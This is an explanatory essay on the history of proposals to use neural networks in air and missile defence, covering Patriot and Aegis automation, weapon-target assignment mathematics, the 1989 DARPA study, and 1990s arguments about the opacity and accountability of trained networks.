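# Delegating air defence decisions to neural networks: the reliability and accountability objections of the 1990s

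## How air defence decisions are made, and what a neural network is

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and stopping them before they reach their targets. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, armed forces also paid for research on neural networks that might take over more of it, for instance by recognising aircraft or choosing which interceptor to fire at which missile. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted by training on examples, rather than on rules written by a person.

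Engineers, opponents of automated warfare and writers on computer ethics wanted to keep neural networks away from lethal decisions. They argued that nobody could read what a network had learned, that testing could not rule out a wild output, and that a human supervisor might not catch one in time. They also warned that nobody might be held accountable if the system killed the wrong people. The strength of these objections depends on what machines in air defence were already doing by 1990, and on how a trained network differs from the software those machines ran.

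### One engagement, step by step

The Patriot missile system, which the United States Army fielded in the 1980s, is a well-documented example of how air defence decisions are made. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the Army's field manual for Patriot crews, breaks an engagement into nine events, which fit into seven steps: detection, tracking, identification, threat evaluation, weapon-target assignment, firing, and assessment of the result.

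Detection and tracking required little work from the crew. Software steered the radar beam across a sector of sky, and nobody sat in the radar vehicle. Once an echo proved steady, the software opened a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. A computer at battalion level then checked whether another battery was already following the same object. If jamming kept the radar from measuring an object's range, that computer could work out the position from the bearings that three or more batteries reported.

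The software identified aircraft by adding up points. It compared each aircraft's location, speed, jamming and replies to an electronic challenge with criteria the crew had entered beforehand. An aircraft gained points for flying in a safe-passage corridor and lost points for entering a prohibited zone. The software classified it as a friend or assumed friend if the total was high enough, hostile if it was low enough, and unknown if it fell in between. It recalculated the total every few seconds, using different point values for peacetime, raised alert and war. Operators could overrule the result, but the Army preferred automatic identification, which it considered faster and more consistent than manual identification.

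Threat evaluation started from the firing rules in force. In a "weapons free" area the software could engage unknown aircraft as well as hostile ones. Under "weapons tight" it could engage only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" it engaged nothing on its own. It then worked out whether the aircraft threatened any of the places on the crew's list, and how long remained to protect that place:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

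If an aircraft is 60 seconds from an airfield and an interceptor needs 35 seconds to meet it, 25 seconds remain to launch. If the result is negative, the shot would come too late. The software re-sorted its queue of targets every second, and a target with fewer than ten seconds left moved ahead of others of the same priority.

Weapon-target assignment, the choice of which interceptors to fire at which targets, was based on the queue. The battalion computer picked the best-placed battery and a reserve. The battery's computer picked the launcher and set aside radar time for guiding the missile. Just before firing, it sent the target one more electronic challenge. A valid coded reply cancelled the launch, but if the challenge equipment was out of order, the software skipped the check and proceeded with the launch. After a launch, the software recorded a probable kill if contact with the missile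 ended at the predicted moment, and sent the target back for evaluation if no confirmation came.

All of this has to happen quickly. Phillips worked through the naval case in *Battle Group Operations* in 1981. A missile flying at three times the speed of sound covers 100 nautical miles in about three minutes. In that time the fleet must complete twelve operations, from opening a track to launching a second interceptor if the first misses. That leaves an average of fifteen seconds each, and the interceptor's flight takes up much of the total. Several dozen such sequences may run at once. A ship defending only itself has less time. Roe, in *An Operational Computer Program to Control Self Defense Surface Missile System Operations*, put the typical interval from detection to engagement at 20 to 70 seconds. Single steps then last only a few seconds. Patriot's battalion operators, for example,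 received an alert if an electronic challenge had not succeeded after four seconds.

By 1990, software could carry out every step in a Patriot battery and in Aegis, the air defence system of the newest American cruisers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes Aegis as one automated system "from detection to kill", with a radar that can follow more than 100 targets. Aegis crews entered criteria into the computer in advance, and the system acted automatically on any target that met them. The Seasparrow missile system, on 59 American and 53 allied ships, could also run without an operator's help. People still set the values beforehand, settled conflicting identifications and, with Seasparrow, judged from a console whether a shot had hit. Roe reported in 1991 that some console operators were severely overloaded, and that planners were considering using artificial intelligence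 to adapt the engagement rules to conditions.

In the late 1980s Seward and Barry, two Canadian defence researchers who worked on electronic warfare (EW), complained in *An EW Perception of Requirements for Maritime Sensor and Weapon Integration* that the typical warship did not combine its sensor data effectively or coordinate its weapons. A ship might, for example, shoot at a missile that a decoy had already drawn away. To show what coordination could achieve, they calculated that if an attacking missile must get through six phases, and the defence cuts its chance of surviving each to 60 per cent, its chance of hitting the ship is 0.6⁶, or less than 5 per cent. Single weapon systems were already highly automated, but there was little automation between them, so most of the unfinished work was in battle management, the coordination of sensors, weapons and communications across a whole defence.

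### Four degrees of delegation

The engagement decision is the decision to fire on a particular target. A commander can hand it to a machine in four degrees:

1. The machine advises. It recommends a target or a weapon, and a person orders the shot.
2. The machine fires with consent. It prepares the engagement and waits for a person to approve it.
3. The machine fires unless a person stops it.
4. The machine fires with no human able to intervene.

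SAGE, the computer system used to direct the air defence of the United States from the late 1950s, advised human operators. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, its computers built tracks from radar reports and highlighted the defences that could make an intercept, and operators then gave the order. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a later system that also advises operators on the ground, by rating the threat from each aircraft.

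Patriot offered two other degrees on one console. In semiautomatic mode, the software sorted the queue of targets and fired at each one only with the operator's consent, given by pressing a button. In automatic mode, which was supervised, the system fired unless someone stopped it. The U.S. Army preferred automatic mode because of the "anticipated intensity of future conflicts". Crews could set an override time of 0 to 30 seconds, during which a target had to stay on the screen before launch. At zero, the operator still had a veto but no guaranteed time to use it. This fell just short of the fourth degree because the crew could still destroy any missile in flight by shutting off the radar.

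The Pentagon's 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both the third and fourth degrees. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), it is a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...", including one that an operator supervises. By that definition, a 1987 Patriot battery in automatic mode was already an autonomous weapon. Because machines running hand-written software could already fire, the dispute over neural networks was never simply about whether a machine may do so.

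### A network small enough to work out by hand

A tiny example network for telling attack aircraft from airliners could have three inputs: an aircraft's speed, its height and the size of its radar echo, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All three feed two hidden units, A and B, called "hidden" only because they are neither inputs nor outputs. A and B feed a single output, where a value near 1 means attack aircraft and a value near 0 means airliner. Signals run in one direction only, so this is a feedforward network.

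Every unit does the same small calculation, which Roth, in *Neural-Network Technology and Its Applications*, set out in 1988. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a threshold T, and passes the sum through a function f that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ − T)

A common choice is f(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose that a fast, low aircraft with a small echo is encoded as 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, that the thresholds are zero, and that the starting weights are those in the "before" column of the table below. Unit A computes 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 1.1, which f turns into 0.750. Unit B computes −0.1, which f turns into 0.475. The output unit subtracts B's result from A's to get 0.275, which f turns into 0.568. This is in fact an attack aircraft, so the right answer was 1, and the network's output is only slightly closer to 1 than to 0.

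Training corrects this a little at a time. Let the error E be the squared gap between the output and the right answer, here about 0.19. Backpropagation is a method for calculating how much E would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers E:

change in w = −ε × ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step (1 in this example). For the two weights that lead into the output the calculation is direct. For the other six there is a difficulty, because nobody has laid down what A or B ought to have produced. Roth refers to this as the credit-assignment problem. Backpropagation gets round it with the chain rule of calculus: it takes the error at the output and works back through the weight that connects each hidden unit to it.

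| Connection | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| speed to A | 2.000 | 2.032 |
| height to A | −1.000 | −0.992 |
| echo to A | −1.000 | −0.988 |
| speed to B | −1.000 | −1.042 |
| height to B | 2.000 | 1.989 |
| echo to B | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| A to output | 1.000 | 1.159 |
| B to output | −1.000 | −0.899 |

With the new weights, the same aircraft scores 0.613. Real training usually starts from random weights and repeats this procedure many times over a whole training set, the examples used to set the weights. Engineers can freeze the weights before the network enters service or let the network keep adjusting them. Either way, its usefulness depends on generalisation, which is how it behaves on inputs that were not in the training set.

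Hidden units handle cases that no single weighted sum can. Suppose that ordinary aircraft fly either slow and low, like helicopters, or fast and high, like airliners, and that suspicious aircraft fly fast and low or slow and high. No choice of weights on speed and height lets one unit separate the two groups. In *Introduction to Neural Networks*, a primer from the US Army's armament centre, Holder (1992) describes the same pattern as a logic circuit, the "exclusive or", and builds it with a hidden layer. Holder also mentions a classifier, the TRW Mark IV, that could identify an aircraft's type with 95 per cent accuracy from pictures taken directly overhead. No radar on the ground has that view, and Holder thought the technology had a long way to go.

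### Rules that a person can read

Patriot's identification routine and the toy network both add up weighted evidence and compare the total with a threshold. People chose Patriot's points, attached each to a named criterion, and recorded them in a classified manual. An officer with access to the manual who thought a penalty too harsh could look it up and dispute it. In the toy network, by contrast, a calculation produced the weight of −1.042 between speed and unit B, and unit B doesn't stand for anything in particular.

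An expert system, a program that reasons with explicit rules from human specialists, is even easier to question. For example, a rule might treat an aircraft as hostile if it is outside every corridor, gives no reply and is descending towards the ship. A reviewer can read that rule and see that it could also match an airliner with a broken transponder. But Roth pointed out that expert systems are brittle and fail where no specialist can state the rules. Many people can recognise an aircraft from a blurred image, for instance, but few could write down how they do it.

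Networks appealed to engineers for this reason. In AGARD's *Artificial Neural Network Approaches in Guidance and Control* (1991), a set of lectures for NATO's aerospace research group, the German engineer Uwe Krogmann described them as "not programmed but trained", with their knowledge held in the pattern and strength of their connections. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) makes the same distinction between networks and rule-based artificial intelligence. To train a network, its builders need a representative sample of inputs with the right outputs and a procedure for adjusting the weights, but not a theory of the task.

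The drawback was opacity, meaning that people cannot tell from a system's inner workings why it gives an output. Rodgers (1995), in *One day, you may have to switch your brain on*, reported that some financiers in the City of London hesitated to stake large sums on a "black box", and added that without a program nobody could check a network's work for mistakes. The second claim is too strong, because anyone can compare a network's outputs with known answers. All eight weights above can also be inspected, though they don't explain why the network gives an output. Roth had recorded a milder worry, that engineers could validate networks only empirically, by trying them out, and thought that new tools would help. Hand-written software can be opaque too, since a person can read any line of a million-line program without grasping what the whole program will do.

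### Three groups of critics

The objections came from three groups of people, who did not all have the same kind of machine in mind.

Engineers concerned with the safety of neural networks asked how anyone could specify, test and certify one. They mostly wrote about networks in general, and seldom about one that fires a missile.

Critics of automated strategic defence were arguing against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the programme President Reagan announced in 1983 to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. They wrote mainly about conventional software, and some of their arguments apply to neural networks better than others. The argument that a program is too long for anyone to check is weak against a network that runs on a few pages of code. But the impossibility of rehearsing a real attack is a problem for networks too, because nobody can collect training data from one.

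Writers on computing and responsibility asked who answers for harm that a computer helped cause. They too were mostly thinking of ordinary software, though some later turned to machines that learn. With ordinary software, an investigator can at least look for the person who wrote the faulty rule. A trained network has no such rule to trace, but people still chose its training set and approved the system for use.

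## What neural networks were proposed for in air and missile defence

Advocates of automation in air defence argued that officers could not keep up with many simultaneous engagements when they had only minutes or seconds for each. They said that waiting for a person to decide also risked letting a missile reach its target.

The number of possible assignments added to the difficulty. In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans gave the example of a naval battle group that has to decide which interceptors to fire at which incoming missiles, and when. Their other example was a ballistic missile shield that has to protect cities, missile silos and command posts from warheads travelling among decoys, with a limited stock of interceptors. If every interceptor must go to some target, there are four ways to assign two interceptors to two targets, and 10²⁰ ways to assign 20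 interceptors to 10 targets.

The case for using neural networks, rather than just fast computers, was that the signals were too noisy and variable for anyone to write rules about. Roth pointed out in *Neural Networks for Automatic Target Recognition* (1990) that the same target looks different from different angles, and that other objects may partly hide it. Writing rules for every target and background would take an enormous amount of time. A network would save that work, and engineers could refine it later.

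### The DARPA study

In 1987 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked for ideas on neural networks and received almost 300 papers. It then commissioned a national review, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989). Panels of researchers heard some 250 presentations between October 1987 and February 1988. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom they consulted, asked what neural networks are good for, how anyone knows that, and how well other techniques do the same job. These questions came up throughout the study.

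Most of the 77 applications the panels reviewed were simulations on artificial data. The study's overview listed four systems in service and the applications panel counted only two, none of them military. The four in the overview were a program that assessed loan applicants, a monitor for a light-bulb production line, a recogniser for 100 spoken words, and a device that stabilised voice signals on telephone lines.

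Military projects were at an earlier stage. One network learned to tell the sonar echo of a cylinder from that of a rock, as a step towards finding mines. After training on 104 echoes, it correctly classified 90 per cent of another 104, which compared well with human operators. Other teams were trying to recognise targets in noisy infrared images, to follow objects from one sensor scan to the next, and to complete the outline of a tank half hidden by trees.

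The applications panel also named battle management among the problems that seemed to suit networks, because it involves large amounts of data and conditions that keep changing. Doyce Satterfield of the Army's Strategic Defense Command, a panel member, called it the paramount problem of strategic defence in a talk. Paul Werbos, a pioneer of backpropagation, thought battle management too hazardous to hand to a learning system.

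The panel warned that a researcher can easily devise a toy problem on which a network does very well, while real data contain quirks that spoil its performance. It knew of no general way to find hidden problems in advance, apart from the experience of researchers and reviewers, and it asked for shared test problems and databases. It was more hopeful about explanation. In the sonar network, the hidden units seemed to detect features much like the clues that human operators use. But that network had at most 24 hidden units, so the finding is weak evidence about larger networks.

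Researchers most often gave speed and parallel computation as their reasons for using networks, though the panel noted that conventional methods could offer both. The study's general conclusions were that DARPA should take another look at networks and that poor hardware was holding them back; without better simulators and chips, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. *Military Funding*, a student page at Swarthmore College, gives the figure as $390 million and says DARPA identified seven defence uses for neural networks, all in complex sonar, radar or infrared sensors. These systems find and recognise objects before the decision to fire.

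The programme the Pentagon announced in November 1988 was much smaller. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported funding of $33 million over 17 months, with a review before any further spending. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described the plan as a "seed grant" programme that would begin with sonar, speech and automatic target recognition. Most of the money was to go to theory, hardware, and comparing the speed, accuracy and cost of networks with those of established statistical classifiers.

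### Recognising targets and rejecting false alarms

Automatic target recognition means picking out targets in a noisy scene and telling them apart from harmless objects. In 1990 Roth listed a high rate of false alarms among its main problems. A radar usually reports a detection when an echo exceeds a threshold. If a radar examines 100,000 small regions of sky in each sweep, and echoes from waves or hills exceed the threshold in one region in 10,000, the crew sees ten false targets per sweep. Raising the threshold until the rate is one in a million leaves one false target every ten sweeps, but the radar may then miss a small missile's echo. The trade-off is worst near the horizon, where unusually strong stray echoes are common.

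Roth proposed looking for patterns in the radar signal as well as its strength. A matched filter compares a signal with one expected pattern, but a target can produce many patterns, so a radar needs a large bank of filters. This had been impractical on ordinary computers, but neural network hardware could run the filters in parallel. In simulations, the signal-to-noise ratio improved by more than 12 decibels, roughly a sixteenfold gain. Engineers had also built a chip for the purpose.

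A network in this role has no authority to fire, but it can still determine whether an interceptor is launched. If it rejects a real missile as clutter, the missile never appears on the operator's screen. If it classifies an airliner as hostile and the battery is in automatic mode, ordinary software will then launch an interceptor. The objections to networks in lethal decisions therefore apply to some networks that only recognise objects.

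Engineers also used the phrase "false alarm" for mistaken reports of equipment faults. *Neural Network False Alarm Filter* (Aylstock, Elerin and colleagues, 1994) describes work at Raytheon on filtering out these reports, with a military satellite communications system as the test case. The researchers surveyed 19 kinds of network and chose four combinations of network, fault and test method to study further. They concluded that getting real training data was a major challenge, even though equipment faults are far more common than missile attacks.

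### Sharing out the interceptors

Once a defence has a list of hostile targets, it must decide how to divide its interceptors among them. In the standard version of this weapon-target assignment problem, each target j has a value Vⱼ, which measures the harm it will do if it gets through. The probability that one interceptor of type i destroys target j is pᵢⱼ, and the number of such interceptors fired at it is xᵢⱼ. The aim is to choose the numbers xᵢⱼ that minimise the expected loss:

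L = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The product is the chance that target j survives everything fired at it, if each shot succeeds or fails independently of the others.

Suppose a ship has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target. Target A has a value of 10 and target B a value of 4.

| Assignment | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interceptor each | 10 × 0.3 = 3.0 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 | 4.2 |
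| Both at A | 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Both at B | 10.0 | 4 × 0.09 = 0.36 | 10.36 |

The best plan is to fire one at each. But if B were worth 2 instead of 4, the defence should fire both at A and let B through, because that would leave a loss of 2.9, compared with 3.6 from firing one at each.

When all interceptors are alike, assigning them one at a time, each to the target where it reduces the loss most, gives the best answer. When different launchers have different chances against different targets, the problem is NP-complete, as *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) notes, so no known exact method has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A defence with only seconds to act needs a good answer quickly, even if it isn't the best one.

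Wacholder (1989), in *A Neural Network-Based Optimization Algorithm for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, proposed a network for assigning interceptors to targets in ballistic missile defence. Its changing values represent the assignment itself, unlike those of a network that learns to recognise aircraft. A set of differential equations moves these values towards a lower expected loss until they settle. The equations must also respect limits on how many interceptors each launcher has and how many the battle management system allows against each target.

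In a simplified version of the ship example, the network divides two interceptors between A and B, with fractions allowed, and starts with both on A. Moving a little fire to B increases the loss from A at a rate of about 1.1 per interceptor but reduces the loss from B at a rate of about 4.8. The network therefore shifts fire towards B until the two rates are equal, at about 1.38 interceptors for A and 0.62 for B. Rounding to the nearest whole numbers gives the correct answer of one each.

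Wacholder simulated the method on ordinary computers. In every test battle, it settled very close to the best possible assignment, and did so in less than the characteristic response time of one of the network's units. This suggested that a hardware version would be very fast.

Opacity is less of a problem here than in target recognition, because people wrote the objective and anyone can calculate the expected loss of the network's answer and compare it with that of an alternative. The method's weakness is that it takes the target values and hostile labels as given. If B is really an airliner that an earlier step labelled hostile, the method still assigns an interceptor to it, and the calculated expected loss falls by 2.8.

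The values can also determine who goes undefended. Hosein and Athans, using conventional methods, considered ten equally valuable sites, each under attack by ten missiles, and a defence with 200 interceptors. Their algorithm gave 30 interceptors to each of six sites, 20 to a seventh, and none to the other three. On average 5.30 sites would survive, against about 4.74 if each site got 20 interceptors. If the sites are cities, achieving the higher average means leaving three of them undefended. A government might accept that, but somebody would have to make that political judgement before the attack.

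### Saving interceptors for the next wave

A defence that fires all its interceptors at the first wave has none left for the second, so Hosein and Athans studied a "shoot-look-shoot" strategy, in which the defence fires some interceptors, observes the results and fires again. In one small case, with eight interceptors against four missiles, the best plan was to fire four and keep four. *Adaptive Decisions in Ballistic Missile Defense* (1975) shows that researchers had been applying artificial intelligence to interceptor allocation since at least the 1970s.

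A trained neural network entered the problem with Bertsekas, Homer and colleagues, in *Missile Defense and Interceptor Allocation by Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (2000). They modelled an enemy who attacks in waves over several days. The state of the battle, i, consists of the numbers of surviving assets of each type, of interceptors left and of enemy missiles left. If J(i) is the expected loss from that point to the end of the battle under the best possible play, then:

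J(i) = Σₐ P(a | i) × min_d E[g(i, i′) + J(i′)]

Here a is the next attack, d is the defence chosen against it, g is the value of the assets lost in this wave, and i′ is the state that follows. The equation balances losses in this wave against later ones. For example, if firing four interceptors now means an expected loss of 1 in this wave and 6 later, while firing two means a loss of 2 now and 3 later, the defender should fire two.

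A realistic battle has too many states to calculate J for all of them, so the researchers trained a network with one hidden layer to estimate it. The network scores the situation that each possible defence would leave behind, much as part of a chess program scores positions. A separate step then picks the defence with the lowest total.

The team trained the network on simulated battles because there were no correct answers to train on. They began with a simple hand-written rule that assigned interceptors first to the missiles threatening the most valuable assets. They simulated battles under this rule, recorded the losses, and adjusted the network's weights to predict them. They then used the network's predictions to choose defences, which gave them a new policy, meaning a rule that covers every state, and repeated the process with that policy.

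Bertsekas and colleagues tested the method on 24 cases small enough to solve exactly, with mixed results. In some cases the hand-written rule was already optimal or nearly so, and it sometimes beat the trained policies even where there was room for improvement. Performance depended heavily on training settings, which the team had tuned for one particular case. With poor settings, training could "unlearn" the good features of the hand-written rule.

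Training also did not reliably settle on one policy. The policies improved for a while and then fluctuated, so the team had to pick a good one by further simulation. For two of the three methods, they tested the 25 most promising policies in 100 extra simulated battles each, then the best 12 in another 200 each, and continued until a single finalist had been tested in 1,600 more.

The team also tried a much simpler formula, a constant plus a weighted sum of four quantities: the expected number of missiles that would get through, the expected value of the surviving assets, the number of assets and the number of interceptors. Neither the network nor the formula was better in every case, but the formula was easier to train, and a person can read its five weights and see what each one does. There was therefore little reason to accept an opaque network, at least in these small battles.

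The model also assumed that the defender knows how many missiles the enemy has left and that the enemy chooses targets with fixed probabilities. A real enemy would conceal its stock and adapt. The researchers expected the method to work on larger problems, but they would have no exact solutions to those problems to compare it with.

### What reached service, and why the money went away

Little of this research reached service, and what did had little to do with the decision to fire. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* surveyed the results in 2008. The Royal Navy had a neural network system that detected shipboard fires, and the US Navy was close to installing a similar one. A US naval command used a tool containing a neural network to detect intruders on computer networks. Officials had considered neural networks for target recognition on the Comanche helicopter, but the Pentagon cancelled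 the helicopter. An eight-year project to diagnose engine trouble in Abrams tanks produced three generations of working models before losing its funding in 2002.

Leonid Perlovsky of the Air Force Research Laboratory recalled that saying "neural networks" was enough to get funding in the 1990s, but by 2008 he avoided the term when discussing money. Researchers who had lived through this decline gave several reasons for it. Some thought that DARPA had spent too much and expected results too soon. Dennis Braunreiter, of the contractor SAIC, blamed a shortage of data, and engineers admitted that training a network depended more on judgement than on science.

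The networks' reputation as black boxes also hurt them, as did an often-repeated and possibly invented story about a network that learned to recognise cloudy skies instead of tanks. None of the people Defense One quoted mentioned moral objections to automated killing. Their recollections do not show how much each cause mattered, but they suggest that disappointing results did more to end the funding than anti-war critics or ethicists did.

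### Learned components today

Research on interceptor allocation continued after the funding fell. *Approximate dynamic programming for missile defense interceptor fire control* (Davis, Robbins and Lunday, 2017) used the same family of methods as Bertsekas's team, which estimate future losses instead of calculating them exactly. *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies* (Summers, Robbins and Lunday, 2020) found that such methods could outperform American policy at the time. Two decades after the neural network experiments, that policy was still a simple fixed rule, which was to fire two interceptors at each missile. Under this rule, the ship with two interceptors would fire both at A, for a loss of 4.9 instead of 4.2.

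The basic mathematics is still in use. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) uses the same formula but maximises the expected value of the targets destroyed, which in the ship example is 14 − 4.2 = 9.8. The paper also accounts for the cost of each shot and for layered defences.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model, a much larger trained network of the kind behind chatbots, to match interceptors to threats as a battle develops. A person could still calculate the expected loss of any assignment the model produced, but unlike in Wacholder's method, the choice would not come directly from a written objective. The paper is a research proposal and does not establish whether any air defence system in service in 2026 allows a learned component to make engagement decisions.

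## Why nobody could read what a trained network had learned

Critics who called a neural network a black box meant different things. Some meant that its weights contain no readable rules, some that its designers cannot predict what it will do, and others that it cannot produce an explanation for a particular output. Each of these problems affects a different person.

### One misidentified airliner

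After one training step, the small network worked out by hand earlier makes this kind of mistake. Suppose an airliner is climbing away from an airport. It is fairly fast, still low and has a large echo, so its inputs are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.7. Unit A produces 0.607 and unit B produces 0.636, which gives an output of 0.533. If the battery treats any output above 0.5 as an attack aircraft, it will classify the airliner as a target.

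To repair the fault, the designer would like to find the rule behind it. There are only eight weights, but none of them means "suspect low aircraft". Raising the weight between height and unit B from 1.989 to 5 lowers the airliner's score to 0.493, so the network now classifies it correctly. But it also lowers the score of a fast, high attack aircraft with a small echo (0.9, 0.8 and 0.2) from 0.545 to 0.486, so the network now misses that aircraft. Changing a penalty in Patriot's identification routine has side effects too, but an officer can tell which aircraft it will affect.

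The certifier, who must approve the system before it enters service, needs to know which other airliners it will get wrong. A network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same inputs, and anyone can calculate its output for a given aircraft. But the certifier has no short statement of what the network does across all aircraft. Dix (1991), in *Human Issues in the use of Pattern Recognition Techniques*, contrasted networks with statistics. Linear regression finds the straight line with the smallest total of squared distances from the data, so its users know what kind of answer they will get. For most networks, people could describe the procedure exactly but could not say what kind of answer it would give.

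The operator may have twenty seconds and a screen showing "attack aircraft". If the network also gave a reason, the operator could check it against other knowledge. If the reason was low altitude, for example, the operator might remember that there is an airport nearby. Dix described the same need among clerks at a credit company that used a network to vet loans. A clerk who can tell a customer that the problem was an old mortgage debt may learn that the lender had been sending its letters to the wrong address, which would not come up if the clerk could only say that the computer refused the loan.

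Engineers could look for the reason afterwards by changing one input at a time. The airliner would have scored 0.484 at a height of 0.6, and 0.493 at a speed of 0.5. Either change alone would have corrected the identification, so the airliner's low height and its high speed explain the error equally well. A network with hundreds of inputs would have a great many such explanations, and no operator would have time to test them during an engagement.

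Opacity can also hide a policy that people would reject if they saw it. Some British lenders refused loans to anyone whose house had previously belonged to a defaulter, until a public controversy led to official condemnation. Dix thought nobody could have attacked the practice if it had been spread across a network's weights. Withholding a sensitive fact from a network is not enough to prevent such a policy, because the network may infer the fact from others. An air defence network that never received an airliner's nationality might still infer it from the route.

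### "Take it or leave it"

Johnson, Hallam and Picton argued in *Safety critical neural computing* (1990) that conventional networks contain no prior knowledge of their task, cannot explain their output and cannot communicate with human decision-makers in human terms. The person in charge can often only "take it or leave it". The paper discussed safety-critical uses in general rather than weapons, but an air defence crew that rejected a network's output might let a missile through.

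They also developed a mathematical theory of black-box classifiers, which covered most of the best-known kinds of network. The limitations they discussed included an inability to predict systems whose behaviour jumps suddenly, takes several values at once or is chaotic. Aircraft identification can present the first two difficulties. The right label may change abruptly when an aircraft leaves a safe-passage corridor, and if two aircraft have the same speed, height and echo, one may be a friend and the other an enemy.

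Johnson and colleagues considered it worse that these classifiers cannot detect such a case, or data unlike anything they were trained on. The small network has this defect because it can only place an object somewhere between airliner and attack aircraft, so it will give a score to a weather balloon as well as to a bomber.

A story in Dix's chapter shows why this weakens the evidence that a classifier provides. Police had a blurred photograph of a car, and a program designed for astronomical images sharpened it until the number plate was readable. The program contained no information about number plates and could as easily have produced hieroglyphics or rubbish, so the readable plate was good evidence. The result would have been less convincing from a program trained to find only letters and digits, since it might have found them in any blur.

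As a remedy, Johnson and colleagues proposed joining the network to a knowledge-based system, such as an expert system, which can list the rules it used. They considered three ways of combining the two and ended with a general design for safety-critical work. Johnson and Picton published a journal version, *Safety-critical neural computing*, in 1993.

Dix described a system by Kozato and De Wilde in which a neural network guides the search of an ordinary expert system, which then builds an argument from its rules. Dix compared this to mathematics, where nobody can fully explain how a discovery came about but anyone with the training can check the proof.

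In air defence, the network might label an aircraft hostile, and the expert system would then look for rules that support the label. If it found none, it could refer the case to the operator.

This would give the operator something to dispute, and it would catch some of the network's more implausible errors. But the printed reasons would support the label without showing how the network had reached it. If the network labelled an airliner hostile, and the airliner happened to fit a rule for hostile aircraft, the operator would see a plausible argument for a mistake that the network had made for some other reason. The arrangement also brings back the need for rules that specialists can state.

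### Turning a trained network back into rules

Other researchers in the 1990s tried to extract rules from the network itself. One method searches each unit for combinations of inputs that are sufficient to switch it on. It works as follows:

1. Turn each input into a yes-or-no question. Here the questions are whether the aircraft is fast, whether it is high and whether its echo is large, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.
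2. Treat each unit as a switch that is on when its weighted sum exceeds its threshold, which is zero in this network.
3. For each hidden unit, find the smallest sets of answers that switch it on whatever the other answers are.
4. Do the same for the output unit, with the hidden units as its inputs.
5. Substitute the rules for the hidden units into the rule for the output, so that only the original questions remain.

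Unit A comes on whenever the aircraft is fast, because even if the aircraft is also high and has a large echo, the sum is 2.032 − 0.992 − 0.988 = 0.052, which is above zero. Unit B comes on if the aircraft is high, or if it has a large echo and is not fast. Unit A is enough to turn the output on, even when B is also on, because 1.159 − 0.899 = 0.260, which is above zero. After substitution, unit B drops out, leaving one rule: if an aircraft is fast, it is an attack aircraft.

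Anyone can read that rule and see that it would condemn every airliner. The network itself, however, does not follow it in every case:

| Aircraft | Network's output | Network's label | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, low, small echo | 0.688 | attack | attack |
| fast, low, large echo | 0.604 | attack | attack |
| fast, high, small echo | 0.552 | attack | attack |
| fast, high, large echo | 0.452 | airliner | attack |
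| slow, low, small echo | 0.532 | attack | airliner |
| slow, low, large echo | 0.416 | airliner | airliner |
| slow, high, small echo | 0.383 | airliner | airliner |
| slow, high, large echo | 0.329 | airliner | airliner |

The rule gives a different answer from the network in two of the eight cases, including the ordinary airliner at cruising height. The errors arise because the method treats each unit as either fully on or fully off. Unit A's sum is only 0.052, so its output is 0.513, roughly halfway between off and on, but the method counts it as fully on. The approximation is better if training has pushed the units' outputs close to 0 or 1. A certifier who relied on the extracted rule without checking this could approve a network that behaves differently from the rule.

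With three questions, a full table is a better guide than the rule. This one shows that the network labels a slow, low aircraft with a small echo, such as a light aeroplane, as an attack aircraft, which is a fault the designer can work on. But the table doubles in size with every extra question, so thirty questions would need more than a billion rows. An exhaustive search for sufficient combinations grows in the same way. Programs could limit the search to short rules, at the risk of missing long ones.

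The inputs can also make a network hard to understand. An officer understands "fast" and "high", but a network that examines raw radar signals may have inputs such as the strength of the 212th sample. A correct rule about that sample would be no easier to discuss than a weight. Even a readable rule may be a bad one. Dix imagined a program that learned a decision tree and refused someone credit for being $200 overdrawn and having a birthday on a Tuesday, where the customer could follow every step without learning why the birthday mattered.

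### Whether officers are any easier to read

Defenders of neural networks could reply that people are black boxes too. Lambert (1992) came close to this argument in *Correctness of NNs*, a contribution to an online discussion of the reliability of neural networks. Lambert, who worked on computer vision at the University of Strathclyde, described a pilot's brain as a neural network that makes mistakes, but still preferred it to a computer flying the aircraft. A pilot who meets something unforeseen can draw on experience and may choose correctly, whereas Lambert expected the computer to crash the aircraft. The computer in this comparison ran conventional software, and the argument was about coping with surprises rather than giving reasons. It still raises the question of why people who trust a pilot whose brain nobody can read should insist on reading a network's weights.

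Investigators can question an officer about a decision, which they cannot do with a trained network. The officer's account is unreliable evidence of what caused the decision. Dix accepted that people justify their judgements after the event, and that these explanations rarely account fully for what they did. But having to state a reason can still expose a seriously flawed intuition. If the officer says an aircraft was descending and the radar record shows it climbing, the account reveals a mistake, whether or not that belief caused the decision.

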